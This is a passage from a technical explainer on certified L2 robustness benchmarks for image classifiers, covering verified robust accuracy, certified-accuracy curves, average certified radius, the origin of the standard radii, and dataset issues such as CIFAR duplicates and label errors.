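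In the KW and BCP rows, the two figures may belong to different trained copies of a network, because Leino and colleagues took the VRAs from the original papers where they could but ran PGD themselves where those papers gave no result. PGD changed 2.5% of predictions for CRM and 7.8% for GloRo, but the two research groups chose their own attack settings, so part of that difference could come from a weaker attack on CRM.

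On Tiny-ImageNet at the same radius, the gap is 9.9 points for GloRo (32.3% under attack, 22.4% VRA) and 5.1 points for CRM (23.0% and 18.0%). On MNIST, where the perturbations can be much larger, GloRo's gap is 2.1 points at a radius of 0.3 and 19.1 points at 1.58, with a separate network trained for each radius. CRM's gap at 1.58 is 24.7 points, although its VRA of 63.4% is slightly higher than GloRo's.

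### What a wide or narrow gap means

If the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is narrow, both must be close to the network's true robust accuracy. If it is wide, at least one is far off, but the gap does not show which. The certificate may have failed to verify inputs that are robust, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples.

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is more informative when only the attack or only the certificate changes. For example, the plain product of layer constants certified barely 1% of images at radius 1.58 for a CRM network on MNIST. The network keeps 88.0% accuracy under attack, so its gap would be about 87 points with this certificate. Almost all of the extra gap would come from the certificate, since the network and the attack would be the same.

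For GloRo's CIFAR-10 network, the looseness of the layer product accounts for at most about six of the 10.8 points, as the search for the network's true Lipschitz constant showed. The other five or so could come from using a global constant where the network is locally flatter, from the formula that converts the margin into a radius, or from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist. A stronger attack, such as the 2020 ensemble AutoAttack, could lower the upper figure but could not change the VRA.

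A network can have a narrow gap and still perform poorly. The constant classifier's gap is zero because its clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and VRA are all 10%. KW has the narrowest gap in the table, but its accuracy under attack (56.2%) is lower than GloRo's VRA (58.4%). If both KW figures describe the same network, GloRo is more robust than KW on this test set, however loose either certificate is.

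If one network's VRA exceeds another's accuracy under attack, its true robust accuracy must be higher. If the networks' ranges from VRA to accuracy under attack overlap, either network could be more robust.

In Fazlyab and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet table, a variant of Huang's network called Local-Lip-G has the highest accuracy under attack, 34.2%, but the lowest VRA of any network trained for robustness, 13.2%. GloRo's range from VRA to accuracy under attack, 22.4% to 32.3%, lies entirely inside Local-Lip-G's. Local-Lip-G would therefore rank first on a benchmark based on attacks, but last among the networks trained for robustness on one based on certificates. These figures aren't enough to tell which ranking is closer to the truth.

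The same test helps interpret increases in VRA over time, which can come from a more robust network or a tighter certificate. Only a more robust network is harder to attack. LipNeXt L32W2048 has a VRA of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, four points above GloRo's accuracy under attack. If LipNeXt's certificates are sound, tighter certificates can't explain all of the improvement from 2021 to 2026. AOL Large's VRA of 64.0% is between GloRo's VRA and its accuracy under attack, so it does not show that AOL Large is more robust than GloRo.

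### The certified-accuracy curve

VRA at one radius counts each image as a yes or a no. At 36/255 (about 0.141), an image with a certified radius of 0.142 counts and one with a radius of 0.140 does not. An image with a radius of 3 counts the same as one with a radius of 0.142.

The certified-accuracy curve plots VRA against every radius from zero upwards, which preserves the distances. It starts at the clean accuracy and drops by 1/n at the certified radius of each correctly classified image. For the ten invented images, it starts at 80%, drops to 70% just beyond 0.02 and to 60% just beyond 0.09, and reaches zero beyond 0.52. The three VRA columns in a results table give three points on this curve.

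A training change can raise VRA at one radius and lower it at another, which a result at a single radius can't show. Lai and colleagues trained the medium version of BRONet with and without logit annealing, a new loss function that gives less weight to images that already have large margins. On CIFAR-10, the new loss raised clean accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2% and VRA at 36/255 from 68.9% to 69.7%. But VRA fell from 56.3% to 55.6% at 72/255 and from 42.7% to 40.7% at 108/255.

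When two models' verified robust accuracy curves cross, which model ranks higher depends on the radius. AOL Large is 2.4 points behind L32W2048 at 72/255 and 5.7 points ahead at 108/255. The table doesn't show where the ranking changes, but if both curves fall in a straight line between those radii, they cross near 83/255, or about 0.32.

The points in a row form a curve only if they come from the same network. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1 on the full ImageNet dataset. Their largest design, when trained for 36/255, has a VRA of 41.2% at that radius and a clean accuracy of 57.0%. The version trained for radius 1 has a VRA of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Joining the two VRAs with a line would make the design look better than either trained version, because neither network has both.

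The curve also gives summary statistics of the radii. Lai and colleagues compared the distribution of radii on CIFAR-100 for three losses. With the standard loss, the median radius was 0.258. Adding the reward for larger margins that Singla and colleagues introduced raised the median to 0.275, but also raised the variance from 0.073 to 0.100 and made the distribution more skewed, with a longer tail of very large radii. Logit annealing gave a higher median, 0.284, with a variance of 0.080 and the least skewed distribution of the three. They argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant has limited capacity and cannot widen every margin at once, so a loss that keeps rewarding already large margins takes capacity away from other images.

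These medians almost certainly leave out the misclassified images. A median of 0.284 over the whole test set would mean a VRA of 50% at a radius of roughly 72/255, and none of the CIFAR-100 networks in the paper exceeds 38% at that radius. Like the certified share, the medians therefore cover a different set of images for each network.

### The average certified radius

Curves are hard to rank, so researchers on randomized smoothing often reduce each one to a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). This is the sum of the certified radii over all n images, divided by n, with a radius of zero for every wrong prediction. In the invented example, the eight correct images have radii that sum to 2.09, so the ACR is 0.209.

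ACR is the area under the certified-accuracy curve. A correctly classified image with radius rᵢ raises the curve by 1/n at every radius from zero to rᵢ, so it adds rᵢ/n to the area, the same amount it adds to the average.

ACR has the advantage of using every radius without requiring anyone to choose an ε. If an image's radius grows from 0.02 to 0.14, the image becomes harder to attack and ACR rises slightly, although VRA does not change at any of the three standard radii. But a few images can dominate the average. If the radius of image 1 grew from 0.52 to 1.52, ACR would rise by almost 50%, from 0.209 to 0.309, while every VRA column stayed the same. If instead the radii of images 5 and 6 both fell to 0.14, VRA at 36/255 would drop from 60% to 40%, but ACR would drop only from 0.209 to 0.199.

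Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that research on smoothing should stop using average certified radius (ACR). They prove that a constant classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR if the evaluator classifies enough noisy copies of each image. Their example has two classes, each containing half the images, and compares a constant classifier with one that classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, and so gets every image right. With 50 copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher ACR (0.565 against 0.544). With 100 copies its ACR is lower (0.750 against 0.756), but with 200 or more it is higher again (0.913 against 0.909 at 200).

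Part of the problem is that the radius in the smoothing formula grows very steeply as the share of noisy copies classified correctly approaches 100%. With a noise level of 1, raising that share from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, the same gain of 0.7 as raising it from 0% to 76% on a hard image. A training method can therefore increase ACR more by improving on easy images than by learning hard ones.

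Sun and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the leading training methods classified fewer noisy copies of the hard images correctly than plain training with noise did. They then discarded the hard images during training, gave extra weight to the easy ones, and pushed accuracy on the easy ones as close to 100% as possible. This produced the highest average certified radius (ACR) on CIFAR-10 at the time. They also surveyed thirteen smoothing papers from major conferences, ten of which trained or designed their own model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

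Only some of this criticism applies to deterministic certificates. For a Lipschitz-bounded network, the radius is proportional to the margin when a single competing class sets the limit, so it doesn't rise steeply near certainty. It also doesn't depend on how many noisy copies are sampled. But the constant classifier does even better here: its ACR is infinite, because it has an unlimited radius on the tenth of CIFAR-10 images it classifies correctly.

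The preference for easy images also remains. Lai and colleagues tested a reward for larger margins. Averaged over the training set, this reward is ACR multiplied by a constant, at least for a network that uses the √2 formula. The longer tail of large radii that it produced on CIFAR-100 is therefore the kind of distortion we would expect from training for ACR.

ACR also depends on radii that the standard tables leave out. Of the two networks whose curves cross, L32W2048 has the larger area up to 108/255, about 0.28 against 0.26 for AOL Large, but AOL Large's curve falls much more slowly. If each curve continued down in a straight line at the rate of its last step, ACR would be about 0.48 for AOL Large and 0.36 for L32W2048. These figures are rough because real curves need not be straight, but in this estimate AOL Large's lead comes from perturbations larger than any in the table.

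VRA at a fixed radius resists this kind of distortion because each image adds at most 1/n, however large its certified radius. It is also easy to interpret. Its drawbacks are that someone must choose the radius and that researchers can tune a network to do well at that radius alone.

Sun and colleagues recommend replacing ACR with the distribution, across test images, of the share of noisy copies that the network classifies correctly. For a deterministic certificate, the closest equivalent is the certified-accuracy curve. A 1-Lipschitz network needs almost no extra computation to produce it, because the forward pass used to certify an image at 36/255 gives a radius that can be reused at every other point on the curve.

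## The fixed radii: 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1

A network's VRA depends heavily on the radius, and the benchmark's radii look odd. The smallest, 36/255, dates back at least to an appendix from 2018. The next two, 72/255 and 108/255, are two and three times that value, and the radius of 1 comes from a different line of research.

### Where the radii came from

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) trained certified networks more than ten times larger than earlier ones. Their main experiments used the L-infinity norm. On CIFAR-10, the smaller of their two radii was 2/255, which lets an attacker change every colour value by up to two steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

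For an appendix on L2 perturbations they wanted a radius of comparable size. The L-infinity region is a cube, so they looked for a ball with about the same volume and used the conversion

ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞

where d is the number of dimensions. They describe this as an overestimate within a constant factor. For MNIST, whose images have 784 grey values, an L-infinity radius of 0.1 becomes an L2 radius of 1.58. They add that any two digits in MNIST are at least 3.24 apart, about twice that radius. For CIFAR, they report that 2/255 becomes 36/255.

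The formula gives the CIFAR figure only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels in a 32 × 32 image. Each pixel has three colour values, which an attacker can change separately. Counting all of these values makes d 3,072, and the formula then gives 62.5/255. Wong and colleagues don't state which d they used, but they seem to have counted pixels. The two counts agree for MNIST because its images are greyscale.

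The match in volume is also very loose. A ball with the same volume as the cube would have a radius of about 54/255, and the 36/255 ball's volume is smaller by a factor with more than 500 digits. The difference is so large because, in 3,072 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion.

Radii that give equal volume can also differ in difficulty. On CIFAR-10, the residual network of Wong and colleagues had a VRA of 53.9% when trained and tested at the L-infinity radius, and 52.0% at the L2 radius. On MNIST, their small network had a VRA of 95.5% at the L-infinity radius and only 43.5% at the L2 radius of matching volume. One likely reason is that an L2 budget of 1.58 can turn two black pixels white, while an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can only make a black pixel dark grey.

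Leino and colleagues still used both 1.58 and 36/255 in 2021. It is less clear who first used 72/255 and 108/255. By 2021, Singla and colleagues were using 108/255 to argue that the guarantees of existing 1-Lipschitz networks shrank too fast as the radius grew. Their example was a CIFAR-10 network whose VRA fell by about 30 points between 36/255 and 108/255. A year later, Singla and Feizi compared their networks at all three radii, but they give no reason for the choice in the main text. The simplest explanation is that researchers wanted a harder test and took multiples of 36/255, which they were already using.

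The radius of 1 is customary in work on randomized smoothing. Hu and colleagues report it on ImageNet, next to 36/255, for that reason.

Nobody seems to have rescaled 36/255 for larger images. The 2018 formula, again counting pixels, would give 72/255 for Tiny-ImageNet's 64 × 64 images. For 224 × 224 images, a common size for ImageNet, it would give 253/255, or 0.99, which is almost exactly the smoothing radius, though apparently by coincidence.

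### How large the perturbations are

An attacker can spread an L2 budget over the whole image or concentrate it on fewer values. The table shows how many grey levels each affected value can move at each radius if they all move by the same amount. The patch in the table is 4 × 4 pixels, which has 48 colour values.

| Radius | Every value, CIFAR | Every value, Tiny-ImageNet | One 4 × 4 patch | One value |
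|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.141) | 0.65 | 0.32 | 5.2 | 36 |
| 72/255 (0.282) | 1.30 | 0.65 | 10.4 | 72 |
| 108/255 (0.424) | 1.95 | 0.97 | 15.6 | 108 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 36.8 | 255 |

Dividing the radius by √3,072 (about 55.4) gives the CIFAR column, and dividing it by √12,288 (about 110.9) gives the Tiny-ImageNet column. The same radius therefore allows half as large a change per value on Tiny-ImageNet when the change is spread evenly.

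At 36/255, a change spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image is less than one level per value, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. An attacker who has to save the altered image in such a file can change at most 1,296 (36²) of the values, by one level each. The certificate covers every image within the radius, including those the file can't record.

Even the largest radius, 1, excludes some changes that sound minor. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.73.

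### The trap in normalised inputs

These radii assume pixel values from 0 to 1. Many image classifiers first normalise their input by subtracting the training set's average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the same number from two images doesn't change the distance between them, but dividing both by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes that distance four times as long.

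Suppose a network is 1-Lipschitz from its normalised input onwards, and an image has a margin of 0.8. The √2 formula gives a radius of 0.566 in normalised units. In pixel units the radius is a quarter of that, 0.141, so the image is only just certified at 36/255. An evaluator who forgot the conversion would count the image as certified at 108/255 too.

The mistake raises the whole column. A VRA reported at 36/255 would be the VRA at 9/255. For a network with the scores of LipNeXt L32W2048 (85.0% clean, 73.2% at 36/255), linear interpolation gives about 82% at 9/255. The error would therefore add nearly nine points, more than most new methods gain.

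The remedy is to treat the division as the network's first layer and include its Lipschitz constant, 1/0.25 = 4, in the product. If the three colour channels have different standard deviations, the constant is 1 divided by the smallest of them. Alternatively, the evaluator can convert the radius to normalised units and test at 0.565, or the designer can leave out the division. A reader can't tell from a results table whether any of this happened, so a paper needs to state its units. Brau and colleagues, for example, state that the distances in their comparison of two classifiers are L2 distances in pixel space.

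### The radius decides the order

Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table lists ten networks trained without generated data. AOL Large ranks eighth of the ten at 36/255, fourth at 72/255 and first at 108/255. LipNeXt L32W2048 falls from first at 36/255 to second at 72/255 and fourth at 108/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | VRA at 36/255 | VRA at 108/255 | Points lost between the two radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
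| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 15.0 |
| SLL X-Large | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 | 17.7 |
| LipNeXt L32W1024 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 25.3 |
| LipNeXt L32W2048 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 29.9 |
| CPL XL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 | 31.4 |

AOL Large and SLL X-Large have the lowest clean accuracies of the ten networks but the two highest scores at 108/255. L32W2048 loses 29.9 points between the radii, about as much as the network that Singla and colleagues criticised in 2021.

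Hu and colleagues acknowledge AOL's lead at 108/255 but say that it comes with a substantial drop in clean accuracy and in VRA at the other radii. Their criticism is fair at 36/255, but at 72/255 AOL Large beats LiResNet, a much more recent network, by a tenth of a point.

Such reversals also occur on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, BRONet has a higher VRA than SLL X-Large at 36/255 (40.2% against 36.7%) but a lower one at 108/255 (20.3% against 22.2%). On Tiny-ImageNet, LiResNet is ahead of Sandwich at 36/255 (26.2% against 24.7%) but behind it at 108/255 (8.9% against 13.4%). L32W2048, however, has the highest VRA on Tiny-ImageNet at every radius.

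The order can change with the radius even between two sizes of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the smaller LipNeXt, L32W1024, trails the larger one by 2.0 points at 36/255 but leads it by 2.6 at 108/255. Hu and colleagues say that further enlarging the network raises clean accuracy but lowers VRA. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on its training images stops generalizing to new ones because the training set is too small.

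### Loss settings that favour a radius

The designers of a network can choose, to some extent, where on its curve it does well. Brau and colleagues describe a widely used loss with two settings for this, an offset m and a temperature t:

loss = t · CrossEntropy(softmax((F(x) − m · e_y) / t), y)

Here F(x) is the list of class scores, y is the true class, and e_y is a list with a 1 for the true class and 0s elsewhere. Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss. The formula subtracts m from the true class's score, so the loss is low only when the network scores the true class more than m above every other class. A typical choice is m = √2 · L · ε, the margin that the √2 formula requires for a certificate at ε.

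With two classes the loss simplifies to t · ln(1 + exp((m − M)/t)), where M is the true class's score minus the other score and is negative if the prediction is wrong. Its slope shows how hard training pushes to increase M for a given image:

push = 1 / (1 + exp((M − m)/t))

The table gives this push for four invented images and three settings, with L = 1. An offset of 0.20 corresponds to a target radius of 36/255, and an offset of 0.60 to 108/255.

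| M | Certified radius | m = 0.20, t = 0.05 | m = 0.20, t = 0.5 | m = 0.60, t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | none (wrong label) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

With the small offset and the low temperature, training concentrates on images that are misclassified or just short of a certificate at 36/255 and almost ignores the rest. Raising the offset raises the target margin, so training now tries at full strength to increase the margin of the image at 0.30, even though that image is already certified at 36/255.

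Raising the temperature spreads the push more evenly across images. The push on the misclassified image was about 3,000 times as strong as the push on the image with a margin of 0.60, but at the higher temperature it is only about twice as strong. Training then keeps widening margins that are already wide. This fits Brau and colleagues' finding that a higher temperature improves VRA at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. They describe such losses as ways of allocating a fixed budget of margin.

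Prach and Lampert introduced AOL and the temperature in the same 2022 paper, so AOL Large's flat curve may be due as much to its loss as to its layers. The table doesn't show how much each contributes, because Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with a different loss, EMMA, which sets the offset for each image according to the class closest to overtaking the true one. Comparing the layers would require training both networks with the same loss and settings.

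Fazlyab and colleagues and Singla and colleagues each add a reward for a larger certified radius to their loss, with an adjustable weight. In every CIFAR-10 architecture that Singla and colleagues tried, their reward and new activation function together raised VRA at 108/255 by at least 4.96 points and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.56 points. Raising VRA at a large radius therefore doesn't always require a large loss of clean accuracy, at least for networks whose original loss did little to widen margins.

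The largest gains can appear at radii other than the one used in training. Singla and Feizi trained the small network at the end of their CIFAR-10 models against perturbations of 36/255. After their changes, the best VRA at each radius was higher by 3.8 points at 36/255, 6.8 at 72/255 and 7.1 at 108/255. For CIFAR-100 they trained at 0.2, or 51/255, a radius they did not test.

### One network for every radius, or one for each

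Papers usually test one network at all three fractional radii because the radii are close together. The certificate depends only on the trained network, so it is valid whatever radius the training targeted. Each row in the results table then describes a single network that someone could deploy, with one clean accuracy and one curve of certified accuracy against radius.

Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each radius because they judged 36/255 and 1 to be too far apart for a single network. They set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. The clean accuracy of their largest design was 16 points lower when it was trained for the larger radius. In their table, LiResNet's clean accuracy drops by 26.8 points, from 45.6% in the version for 36/255 to 18.8% in the version for 1.

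The LipNeXt version for radius 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0%, and its VRA can't exceed that at any radius. The version for 36/255 has a VRA of 41.2% at its own radius. The radius-1 version must therefore do slightly worse at 36/255, even if all its correct predictions are certified there.

Results from separate networks show how well a design can do at each radius when its builders train for that radius. They are usually higher than the results of a single network used for all the radii, so comparing the two favours the design with separate networks. Readers can usually tell them apart from the clean accuracy column, because a design with a different clean accuracy for each radius must have used more than one network.

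### What an L2 ball leaves out

The radius and the norm define the threat model, the set of changes that an attacker may make. A small L2 ball poorly describes the changes that people consider harmless. Few people would notice if a CIFAR image were brightened by one grey level or by five. The first change has an L2 length of 55.4/255, more than 36/255, and the second has a length of 1.09, more than the largest radius in the benchmark.

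Shifting an image by one pixel can produce an even larger L2 change. Take a CIFAR-sized image that is black on the left and white on the right. Shifting it sideways by one pixel switches one column of 32 pixels between black and white, which changes 96 channel values by 1 each. The L2 length of this change is 9.8, or 69 times 36/255, so no certificate at the standard radii covers it.

An L2 certificate implies some protection in other norms. A perturbation that changes each of d values by at most a has an L2 length of at most a · √d. On CIFAR, a certificate at 108/255 therefore covers all perturbations with an L-infinity size of up to 1.95/255, slightly less than the 2/255 from which 36/255 originally came. A certificate at 36/255 covers only those up to 0.65/255.

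This allows a rough comparison with a network trained directly for the L-infinity norm. AOL Large's VRA of 49.0% at 108/255 implies a VRA of at least 49.0% at an L-infinity radius of 1.95/255. The 2018 residual network that Wong and colleagues trained for the L-infinity norm had a VRA of 53.9% at 2/255, with only about 4 million parameters against AOL Large's 136 million. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters and generated data reaches 55.8% at 108/255, which is slightly higher than the 2018 network's VRA but at a slightly smaller L-infinity radius. AOL Large and LipNeXt may be more robust in the L-infinity norm than this conversion can prove, but obtaining L-infinity guarantees from their L2 certificates takes a much larger network for a similar or lower VRA.

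The conversion yields almost no certificates at 8/255, the usual L-infinity radius in attack-based tests, because it would need an L2 certificate at 1.74, far above the largest standard radius of 1. The residual network that Wong and colleagues trained for an L-infinity radius of 8/255 had a VRA of 21.8%.

The L2 norm has probably lasted partly because it suits the methods that dominate the benchmark. An orthogonal layer preserves L2 lengths exactly but can increase L-infinity sizes. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn a perturbation of (0.71, 0.71) into (1, 0), which raises its L-infinity size from 0.71 to 1. Certified robustness can also be defined with other distances. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues on text classifiers, which measures distance by the number of edits to the text and certifies that fewer than a given number of edits cannot change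 the label.

Wong and colleagues ended their paper by calling for research beyond norm-bounded attacks. They considered it a major open challenge to describe the perturbations that a network should withstand.

There is still a good case for keeping the simple version, because anyone can compute an L2 length without having to agree on how much blur or rotation is realistic. The test is also a reasonable minimum, since a classifier that changes its answer when every value moves by less than one grey level has a defect, even if it withstands other changes. A fixed radius also allows comparisons across years. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the 2018 residual network had a VRA of 52.0%, and L32W2048 has 73.2% without generated data. If a more realistic threat model had replaced this one in between, comparing the two networks would have required retesting the old one.

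## The three datasets and how high a score can go

CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet differ in image size, number of classes and number of training images, and all of these affect VRA.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training images (per class) | Scored images (per class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 (5,000) | 10,000 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 (500) | 10,000 (100) |
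| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 (500) | 10,000 (50) |

The two CIFAR sets share no images or classes, but both come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million web pictures. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) reports that the makers of Tiny Images sent about 75,000 search terms to image search engines and shrank the results to 32 × 32 pixels.

Tiny-ImageNet comes from a Stanford course, CS231n. The download contains 100,000 training images, 10,000 validation images with labels, and 10,000 test images without labels. Researchers need labels to compute a score, so they generally use the validation images, which papers often call "test images". For example, *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on choosing between classifiers, reports accuracy on 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet test images, which are presumably the validation images.

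Hu and colleagues don't name the split in their main text, and they don't mention setting aside separate images for tuning. CIFAR has no official validation set, so researchers who want one must take it from the 50,000 training images. Tuning on the scored images instead tends to make the scores too high.

### From one dataset to the next

LipNeXt L32W2048, trained without generated data, scores much lower on the datasets with more classes.

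| Dataset | Clean accuracy | VRA at 36/255 | Certified share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 77% |

VRA falls by 29.1 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. If the certified share had stayed at 86%, lower clean accuracy alone would have reduced VRA by about 24 points. The smaller share accounts for the other five. From CIFAR-100 to Tiny-ImageNet, the share stays the same, so the whole 9.1-point drop comes from lower clean accuracy.

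More classes make both clean accuracy and certification harder. The certified radius is the smallest quotient over all the rivals of the predicted class, and there are 9 rivals on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 199 on Tiny-ImageNet. Suppose each rival had an independent 0.2% chance of having a boundary too close to a given image. The chance that the image fails would then be 1.8% on CIFAR-10, 18% on CIFAR-100 and 33% on Tiny-ImageNet. Real rivals aren't independent or equally likely to be too close, since a maple tree resembles an oak far more than a bus. But a dataset with more classes is more likely to contain such similar pairs.

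Higher resolution has the opposite effect, because the same L2 radius allows a change only half as large per value on Tiny-ImageNet. If we enlarge two CIFAR images to 64 × 64 by turning each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, the distance between them doubles while the radius stays the same. This may have helped L32W2048 keep its certified share at 77% despite the extra classes. The other five designs that Hu and colleagues list for both datasets had shares 2 to 12 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. Two of those five were noticeably larger in their Tiny-ImageNet versions.

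Doubling LipNeXt's width lowered VRA at 108/255 by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. The gains are unexpected, because robust overfitting should be worst on the latter two, which have only 500 training images per class. One possible reason is that the networks cannot yet fit these harder datasets well enough to overfit them. Hu and colleagues write that Lipschitz-bounded models often underfit even CIFAR-100.

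A shortage of images still seems to matter on CIFAR-100. Generated data raised L32W2048's VRA at 36/255 by 7.1 points on CIFAR-100 (a relative gain of about 16%) and by 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 (about 8%).

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

Some CIFAR test images also appear in the training set, usually in a slightly altered form. To find them, Barz and Denzler trained a small network and used its internal features to match each test image with the most similar training image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

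Barz and Denzler found training-set duplicates for 286 CIFAR-10 test images (2.9%) and 891 CIFAR-100 test images (8.9%). Most were near-duplicates, the same photograph with a different crop, position or colour balance. Duplicates within the test sets bring the totals to 3.25% and about 10%. The true figure for CIFAR-10 may be higher, since they note that Recht and colleagues had put it at 8%.

ResNet-110, an ordinary network, had an error rate of 0% on the CIFAR-10 duplicates and 5.3% on the full test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the duplicates and 26.1% on the full test set.

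Duplicates should raise VRA too, because training widens the margins of training images, and a test image that closely resembles one can have a similarly wide margin. Part of this effect is guaranteed for a Lipschitz-bounded network, because moving the input by a distance d reduces the radius from the √2 formula by at most d. If a training image has a certified radius of 0.5 and its copy in the test set is 0.2 away, the copy has a certified radius of at least 0.3.

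Most duplicates are probably too far apart for this guarantee to help. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes a search of Tiny Images for copies of CIFAR test images, in which most pictures within an L2 distance of 3.0 were duplicates. That distance is about 21 times the radius of 36/255. A copy that far away gets a large margin only if the network has learned to ignore the shift or colour change between the two images. Networks often learn this by training on randomly altered versions of each image.

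Duplicates could add at most 0.8 points to L32W2048's VRA at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 (2.3 if 8% of the images are duplicates) and 5.5 points on CIFAR-100. These limits assume that the network certifies every test image that has a training duplicate. Its VRA on the remaining images would then be 72.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.2% on the full test set, and 38.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 44.1%. The actual effect is probably smaller, since the network would have certified some of these images anyway and may miss others.

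Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from Tiny Images and published the revised test sets as ciFAIR. Across six ordinary networks, the average error rate rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, but two with almost equal scores swapped places on CIFAR-10. VRA rankings might be less stable if some Lipschitz-bounded designs memorise more than others. Running the existing networks on ciFAIR would be enough to test this.

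### Wrong labels

Some test images have the wrong label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten common test sets, including both CIFAR sets. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people then checked them. The rate for a particular dataset can be very different from the average.

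Wrong labels usually lower VRA. If a photograph of a cat has the label "dog", a network that recognises the cat fails on that image at every radius. If 3.3% of the labels were wrong in each CIFAR set and L32W2048 never matched a wrong label, correcting them would raise its VRA at 36/255 by about 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

A wrong label on a test image can also raise the score if a duplicate in the training set has the same wrong label and the network has memorised it. Wrong training labels harm the network by training it to place boundaries between images of the same class.

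The study found that correcting or removing the wrong labels did not change how models ranked by ordinary accuracy. Label errors probably do not change VRA rankings either, since the same mislabelled images count against every network.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

Some researchers have asked whether the images themselves prevent any classifier from reaching a VRA of 100%. Leino and colleagues' proof about global bounds showed that a classifier can't be robust at ε on two images less than 2ε apart if it labels them differently. If two test images that close have different true labels, at most one can count towards VRA.

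Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove a converse. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both correct and robust at radius r on all of them. Their classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. For an image in the data, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A perturbation of length r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than the correct one.

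Yang and colleagues measured distances in the L-infinity norm. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also reports L2 distances. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 2.830 apart, and the closest training and test images are 2.836 apart. Two images with different labels must be at least 2ε apart for both to be certified at radius ε. That distance is 0.28 at 36/255, 0.85 at 108/255 and 2 at a radius of 1. The closest pair is ten times as far apart as 36/255 requires, and the distances would still allow a perfect score at a radius of 1.

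Strictly, the limit on a test score depends on the distances between pairs of test images, which Park and colleagues don't report. The test set is unlikely to contain a much closer pair than the training set, because it has only about 1/25 as many pairs.

For CIFAR-100, the table gives a smallest L2 distance of zero, which means that two identical images have different labels. It also gives a smallest L-infinity distance of 0.067, which is impossible if the images are identical. The zero is more likely to be right, because *OCCAM* reports 3 such cases among 20,000 CIFAR-100 images, 4 among 40,000 Tiny-ImageNet training images, and none for CIFAR-10.

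Each conflicting pair within the scored images lowers the highest possible VRA by only 0.01 percentage points. At the rates reported in *OCCAM*, we expect at most a few such pairs among 10,000 images. If a pair is split between the training and test sets, a classifier can still give the test image its recorded label, although training on the other image pushes it toward a different one.

Park and colleagues give no distances for Tiny-ImageNet. On STL-10, a ten-class dataset of 96 × 96 images, the smallest distance between a training image and a test image with different labels is 12.9. Larger images tend to be further apart, so at the standard radii, probably only identical or nearly identical images with different labels would limit the score on Tiny-ImageNet.

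A perfect classifier can therefore exist for the images in these datasets, but training may not find it. Yang and colleagues' construction needs the labels of the test images, as does the lookup table in Leino and colleagues' proof. A nearest-neighbour classifier works without them, by giving each test image the label of the closest training image. Park and colleagues found that, with L2 distances, it correctly classifies only 35.5% of CIFAR-10 and 17.6% of CIFAR-100 test images before any perturbation.

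Park and colleagues explain this by noting that images of the same class can be 50 or more apart, while images of different classes can be less than 3 apart. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the images. But their theorem gives conditions under which a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors. If the images don't meet those conditions, that shows that pixel distance is a poor guide to content, and a network that relies on something else might still do well.

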